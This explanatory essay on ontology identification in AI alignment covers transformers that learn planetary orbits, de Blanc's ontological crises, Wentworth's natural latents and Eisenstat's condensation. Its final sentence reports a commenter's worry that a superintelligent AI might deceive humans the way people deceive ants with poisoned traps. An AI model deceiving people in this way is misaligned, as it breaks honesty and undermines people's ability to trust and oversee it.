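Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the transformer's failure to the form of its input. Vafa and colleagues had cut each axis into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead and added noise during training so that the network learned to recover from small errors. What it learned depended on how many past positions it could see. With 100 positions, it encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the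 force less well (about 0.9), while with only two it encoded the force almost perfectly (about 0.999). The network that saw 100 positions, which followed Kepler's ellipses, predicted better than the one that saw two.

A standard approximation explains why a short memory favours Newton:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

Here r is the planet's position and a is its acceleration. The two known positions supply the first two terms on the right, so the network has to compute the acceleration. It could do so from the planet's position alone because Liu and colleagues gave the star the same mass in every simulation. If the mass had varied, the network would have needed at least a third position to infer how strongly the star was pulling. The network in this experiment therefore learned the force without having to learn mass.

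It also shows that two networks of the same design, trained on the same orbits, can explain them with different latent variables (quantities inferred to account for the observations). Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from this possibility and ask when one agent's latent variables can be translated into another's.

A network may not use a physical quantity even if researchers can decode it from the network's internal activity. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) trained networks to predict the next state of several simple systems. They found the direction in each network's activity that encoded a conserved quantity, and overwrote it with the value from a different state. In a system with a central force, they could decode angular momentum with an R² of 0.99, but overwriting it had almost no systematic effect on the predicted next state (a correlation of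 0.02). When they attached an output trained to report a quantity that depended on angular momentum, the correlation rose to 1.00. Liao and Cao acknowledge that their method can miss extra copies of the quantity elsewhere in the network. Still, the result makes sense, because a network that already has the full current state can calculate the next one without using what stays constant over thousands of steps.

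Teaching a network about conserved quantities can improve its predictions. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on 100,000 simulated planets and had some of them output angular momentum during training. Over five training runs, this reduced the average squared error in the predicted positions from 0.86 to 0.14, in units of the squared distance between the Earth and the Sun. The predicted force was still only partly right. After further training on 25 known forces per orbit, the best of nine versions scored 0.54 for the direction of the force, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.34 for the plain transformer. Christou and colleagues did not test whether the predicted force grew with mass as it should.

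These results are evidence against convergence for networks that only continue orbits. Wentworth can reply that this task is too narrow to produce the general abilities his hypothesis requires. A single number describing each planet's pull would be more useful to a network that also had to predict how a new moon would move or how a passing spacecraft would change course.

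## Can the example help find human concepts inside an AI's model of the world?

People care about things as they appear in their own model of the world, such as trees, friends and warm houses. An AI acting on their behalf may model the world in quite different terms. An agent's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to model the world. In alignment research, "ontology identification" is the problem of finding what in an AI's ontology corresponds to the things people care about.

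The problem can arise even for a single AI, if it changes its mind about physics. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes a hypothetical agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, so its goal no longer refers to anything in its model.

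De Blanc proposed mapping the states of the new model to those of the old one, so that the agent can score a new state by looking up its old counterpart. He chose this map and one in the opposite direction so that each model could simulate the other as accurately as possible. He tried the method on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor and discovers that the corridor has five places, not four as it had believed. The best map from ten runs matched each end to the corresponding old end and split the new middle place about evenly between the two old middle places, so the goal stayed at the right-hand end. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models.

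Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, poses the problem with a goal that looks easy to define. In its article *Ontology identification problem*, an AI with unlimited computing power has to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, measured by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the programmers treated carbon atoms as basic building blocks and the AI later discovers protons and neutrons, it has to work out which arrangements of them count as carbon. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* adds that the AI faces this difficulty to the extent that it must cope with many possible sets of physical laws.

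Human values raise the same problem. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth argued that people's values depend mostly on latent variables in their own models, things they infer rather than observe directly. Someone who wants other people to be happy wants them to actually be happy, not just look happy. An AI that asks people to rank pictures of possible futures could miss this and learn only that they dislike seeing mass graves in the news. Some latent variables also correspond to nothing in the world, and then it is unclear what a helpful AI should do, for example if a person values the happiness of ghosts and there are no ghosts.

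If the AI uses the person's model, it will make bad predictions wherever that model is wrong, but the things the person values may not be defined in the AI's own model. At the time, Wentworth considered this the main conceptual barrier to alignment.

### Why mass survived Einstein and Vulcan did not

Wentworth's post suggests where a solution might come from. He argues that even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice that trees form a repeating pattern and that examining one tree reveals something about others. He doesn't apply the star example to this problem, but similar reasoning works. If a concept is the information that matters at a distance, any other model that predicts distant things equally well must contain that information in some form. To find a star's mass in an unfamiliar model, we would therefore look for whatever the model uses to predict the orbits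 of distant bodies.

Physics has already been through one such change of ontology. In Newton's theory, a star exerts a force on a planet. Einstein's general relativity has no gravitational force, and the planet follows the straightest available path through curved spacetime. Outside a perfectly round star, the separation ds between two nearby events is:

ds² = −(1 − 2GM/c²r) c²dt² + dr²/(1 − 2GM/c²r) + r²dΩ²

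Here t is time, r measures distance from the centre, dΩ is a small change of angle and c is the speed of light. M is the only property of the star in the formula. Birkhoff's theorem, the counterpart of Newton's shell theorem, shows that the formula holds no matter how the star's density varies with depth. For slow bodies far from the star, it gives the same orbits as Newton's law for a mass M.

However, M is no longer the sum of the masses of the star's particles. In Einstein's theory energy contributes to mass, and particles lose energy when gravity pulls them together into a star. The Sun's M is about two parts in a million less than the total mass its particles would have far apart. For a neutron star the difference is roughly a tenth. An AI that had learned "mass" as a sum over particles would therefore have to revise its definition, unlike one that had learned it as the number that determines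 distant orbits. De Blanc's agent might escape its crisis in a similar way if its programmers defined temperature as the quantity on which thermometers throughout the region agree.

Astronomers eventually discarded some of the latent variables in Newtonian astronomy. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier inferred a planet beyond Uranus from irregularities in Uranus's orbit, and observers in Berlin found Neptune close to where he said it would be. In 1859 he similarly explained a slow turning of Mercury's orbit by proposing matter closer to the Sun. Astronomers named the supposed planet Vulcan, but never reliably saw it. Einstein's theory accounted for Mercury's orbit in 1915 without any extra planet. Astronomers had detected Neptune by both its pull and its light, whereas the case for Vulcan rested almost entirely on Mercury's orbit.

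Even mass carries over only where Newton's theory makes good predictions. In 2015, detectors picked up gravitational waves from two black holes of about 36 and 29 solar masses, which merged into one of about 62. In Newton's theory masses add, so the merged black hole would have had about 65.

### Two moons and one mass

Wentworth later formalized the idea of recovering one fact from several places, using what he calls natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell introduce them with two drawings. Alice draws green and purple lines, then sends Bob a copy without the purple ones, and Bob adds purple lines of his own. The green lines are a natural latent because either picture is enough to recover them, and they account for everything the pictures have in common.

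Jupiter's mass plays the same role for its moons. The formula that gives a star's mass from a planet's orbit, M = 4π²a³/(GT²), also gives Jupiter's mass from a moon's orbit.

| Moon | Distance from Jupiter | Period | Jupiter's mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Io | 421,700 km | 1.769 days | 1.899 × 10^27 kg |
| Callisto | 1,882,700 km | 16.69 days | 1.898 × 10^27 kg |

A natural latent has to meet two conditions:

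- Mediation: the observations are independent once the latent is known. If an astronomer knows Jupiter's mass, Io's orbit tells her nearly nothing more about Callisto's.
- Redundancy: each observation is enough to determine the latent. She can calculate Jupiter's mass from either moon.

Wentworth and Lorell show that two observations have an exact natural latent only if they obey a deterministic constraint and are independent given its value. Under this constraint, a feature of one observation exactly matches a feature of the other, as in the telephone theorem. For the moons, the matching feature is Kepler's ratio a³/T², about 2.40 × 10^16 km³ per day squared for both.

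Jupiter's equatorial bulge does not qualify. It strengthens the planet's pull by about 0.06% at Io but only about 0.003% at Callisto, so an astronomer with the figures in the table could not infer the bulge from Callisto's orbit.

The choice of moons also matters. Europa takes 3.551 days to orbit Jupiter, almost exactly twice as long as Io, because the moons' pulls on each other keep their periods in that ratio. Even if the astronomer knows Jupiter's mass, she can still work out Europa's period from Io's. Jupiter's mass therefore fails the mediation condition for this pair, and a natural latent would also have to include the shared timing of the two orbits.

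### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem in Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same two observations, X₁ and X₂. Their latents, Λᴬ and Λᴮ, may be completely different. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the observations: P[X₁, X₂] is the same in both models.
- Each agent's latent mediates between the observations: P[X₁, X₂|Λ] = P[X₁|Λ] · P[X₂|Λ].

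Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses. The theorem shows that she has this guarantee if and only if her latent is also redundant, which makes it a natural latent.

Suppose Alice can work out her latent from either moon alone. Then the two moons share that information, and Bob's latent contains everything they share, so his latent determines hers. Conversely, suppose Bob's latent determines Alice's whichever valid latent he chooses. He could choose Io's entire orbit, since the two orbits are trivially independent given Io's. That determines Alice's latent only if she can recover it from Io alone. He could also choose Callisto's orbit, so she must be able to recover her latent from Callisto alone too.

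Bob might be a relativist who describes Jupiter by the length 2GM/c², which is about 2.8 metres. Alice gets the mass in kilograms by multiplying this length by c²/(2G). The guarantee is only that Bob's latent determines Alice's, because Bob's may also contain other things, such as Jupiter's colour. But if both latents are natural, each determines the other.

The theorem allows mediation and redundancy to be approximate, with the error measured in bits of entropy, or remaining uncertainty. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with a second batch of 1,000 flips. Someone who sees only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Carol's first note. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty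 about that note.

The two estimates of Jupiter's mass agree to three digits (1.90) but differ in the fourth, so with these figures only a rounded mass is redundant. The proven error bound also worsens as the number of observations grows, so for 1,000 rolls of a die, Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating them as two batches of 500.

The theorem as stated requires the agents to make exactly the same predictions. Newton's and Einstein's predictions for Io differ by a few parts in a billion, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't cover them, though it would be surprising if such a small difference mattered.

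A more serious gap is that natural latents don't always exist, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one for a given human concept. Being a function of a neural network's complete internal state is also a weak condition, because the state might determine Jupiter's mass through a calculation too complicated for any researcher to find. The transformers trained on orbits show that good predictions don't guarantee an easily readable force law. Wentworth and Lorell still expect many systems to use natural latents. Their intuition, which they don't prove, is that a system that has to pass its information through a narrow channel benefits from the smallest variable that mediates, and one that can't rely on any single input benefits from a redundant variable. They also acknowledge that two agents trying to communicate must still work out which words refer to which natural latents.

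### Who chooses the parts?

The definition of a natural latent requires someone to divide the world into observations first. One of the critics who debated the theory with Wentworth in 2023 objected that different divisions give different answers. For example, suppose two particles are always either both on the left or both on the right. If we describe them by their two positions, we can learn which side they are on from either position, so that information is redundant. Physicists often describe the same pair by its centre of mass and the displacement between the particles. With that description, we can learn the side only from the centre of mass, so nothing is redundant.

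The moons give a similar result. Suppose an astronomer keeps one record of the sum of Io's and Callisto's positions over time, and another of the difference. Each record contains both moons' periodic motions, so either one is enough to reconstruct both orbits. The records then share far more than Jupiter's mass, and the natural latent is the complete pair of orbits.

Wentworth replied that the structure of the universe makes some divisions much better than others, because physical influences are local. He argued that it makes little sense to define a variable that mixes the states of five separate patches of space, and that agents don't normally sense the world in that form. The critic remained sceptical, because the centre of mass is a reasonable variable even though it mixes the positions of all the particles.

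Wentworth's reply is convincing for a telescope, which records each moon where it appears in the sky, but less so for an AI trained on text, in which one sentence may combine facts about several distant places. Such an AI could still agree with people about particular instrument readings, and the theorem could start from those.

### Notebooks at an information desk

Condensation, a newer theory that Sam Eisenstat set out in a technical paper, replaces the single latent with many. Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains it by describing an information desk whose clerks answer questions from a set of notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to keep the total amount of fetched text as small as possible, so it helps to put information that several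 answers share into one notebook.

This handles the case of the moons, which was a problem for a single latent. If the questions are about the orbits of Io, Europa and Callisto, one notebook with all three tags would hold Jupiter's mass. Another, tagged only for Io and Europa, would hold the relation between their orbital periods, and a third, tagged only for Callisto, would hold whatever is specific to its orbit.

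Eisenstat proved that any two nearly perfect ways of organising the same information must approximately correspond to each other. *Elementary Condensation* (2026) summarises this as the claim that there is a right answer about which concepts are in the data. According to Demski, researchers could apply the theory to the internal activity of a neural network to look for a more readable set of features. He also notes that a nearly perfect organisation is not always possible, and that the theory ignores how much computation is needed. *Condensation and Relevance* (2026) notes that both theories assume the agents already agree about a few given variables. Eisenstat's theorem therefore doesn't solve the problem of choosing those variables.

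### Soares's doubts

Nate Soares, who had pursued a similar idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined Wentworth's earlier mathematics and thought it was oversold. He shared the hope that even a superintelligence would have to describe a gas by its energy, as people do. He wanted to know whether concepts such as "window" work similarly.

Soares found that one of Wentworth's main theorems applied only to infinitely many variables, but the number of windows is finite. Another theorem started by assuming that a small summary exists, which was what Soares wanted explained. For a star, this would mean assuming the seven numbers instead of deriving them from the law of gravity. Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap. He later said that their discussions took place when he was most optimistic about how widely his mathematics applied.

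The 2025 paper answers the complaint about infinity, because its theorem holds for just two observations and has explicit error bounds. But the paper doesn't show when small summaries exist. Soares also suspects that any definition loose enough to include windows will allow very many natural abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and goals will determine which it uses. If he is right, an AI could share people's concept of mass and still lack many of the concepts people care about most.

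### An inhabited planet and a dead one

Two planets with the same mass, position and momentum have identical point-mass summaries, even if one is inhabited and the other is lifeless. If everyone on Earth died tomorrow, the Earth's mass wouldn't change and the Moon would stay in its orbit. An AI that represented Earth only as a point mass would be missing nearly everything people value about it.

A defender can answer that the point mass was meant only for questions about motion, and that life affects distant things in other ways. Astronomers on another world might detect oxygen and methane together in the Earth's light, or pick up the Earth's radio signals. "Far away" can also mean the next room. A person's mood affects her face, her voice and what her friends remember the next day, so an observer could infer it from several places.

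Even features hidden inside things can qualify. Wentworth's example is the DNA sequence of a tree species. Trees far apart carry nearly the same sequence because they inherited it from common ancestors, and biologists had a concept of the sequence before they could read it.

Facts about individual lives are harder to find in an AI's model. *The Pointers Problem* mentions the hope that someone who went missing ten years ago is living happily, though the person who hopes this may never find out. The missing person's happiness affects the people around them, but an AI elsewhere could predict almost everything else very well without representing it. An AI that only needed to predict well would then have little reason to learn whether the missing person is happy.

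Wentworth is fairly confident that the inputs to human values, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions, but much less confident that the values themselves are. If only the inputs are, researchers might find "person" and "tree" inside an AI's model but no single concept of what is good for people. They would still have to specify how much each thing matters and what to do when values conflict.

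Even the inputs include concepts much less tangible than trees. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes work on natural latents for returning to gases, dogs and trees while rarely discussing friendship, loyalty or goodness. It proposes testing the mathematics on a list of examples that ranges from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness. One commenter suggested adding honesty, and wondered whether the concept applies only between agents of roughly similar ability. People who set poisoned ant traps deceive the ants but don't usually think they are lying to them, and the commenter worried that a superintelligent AI might see its dealings with humans the same way.
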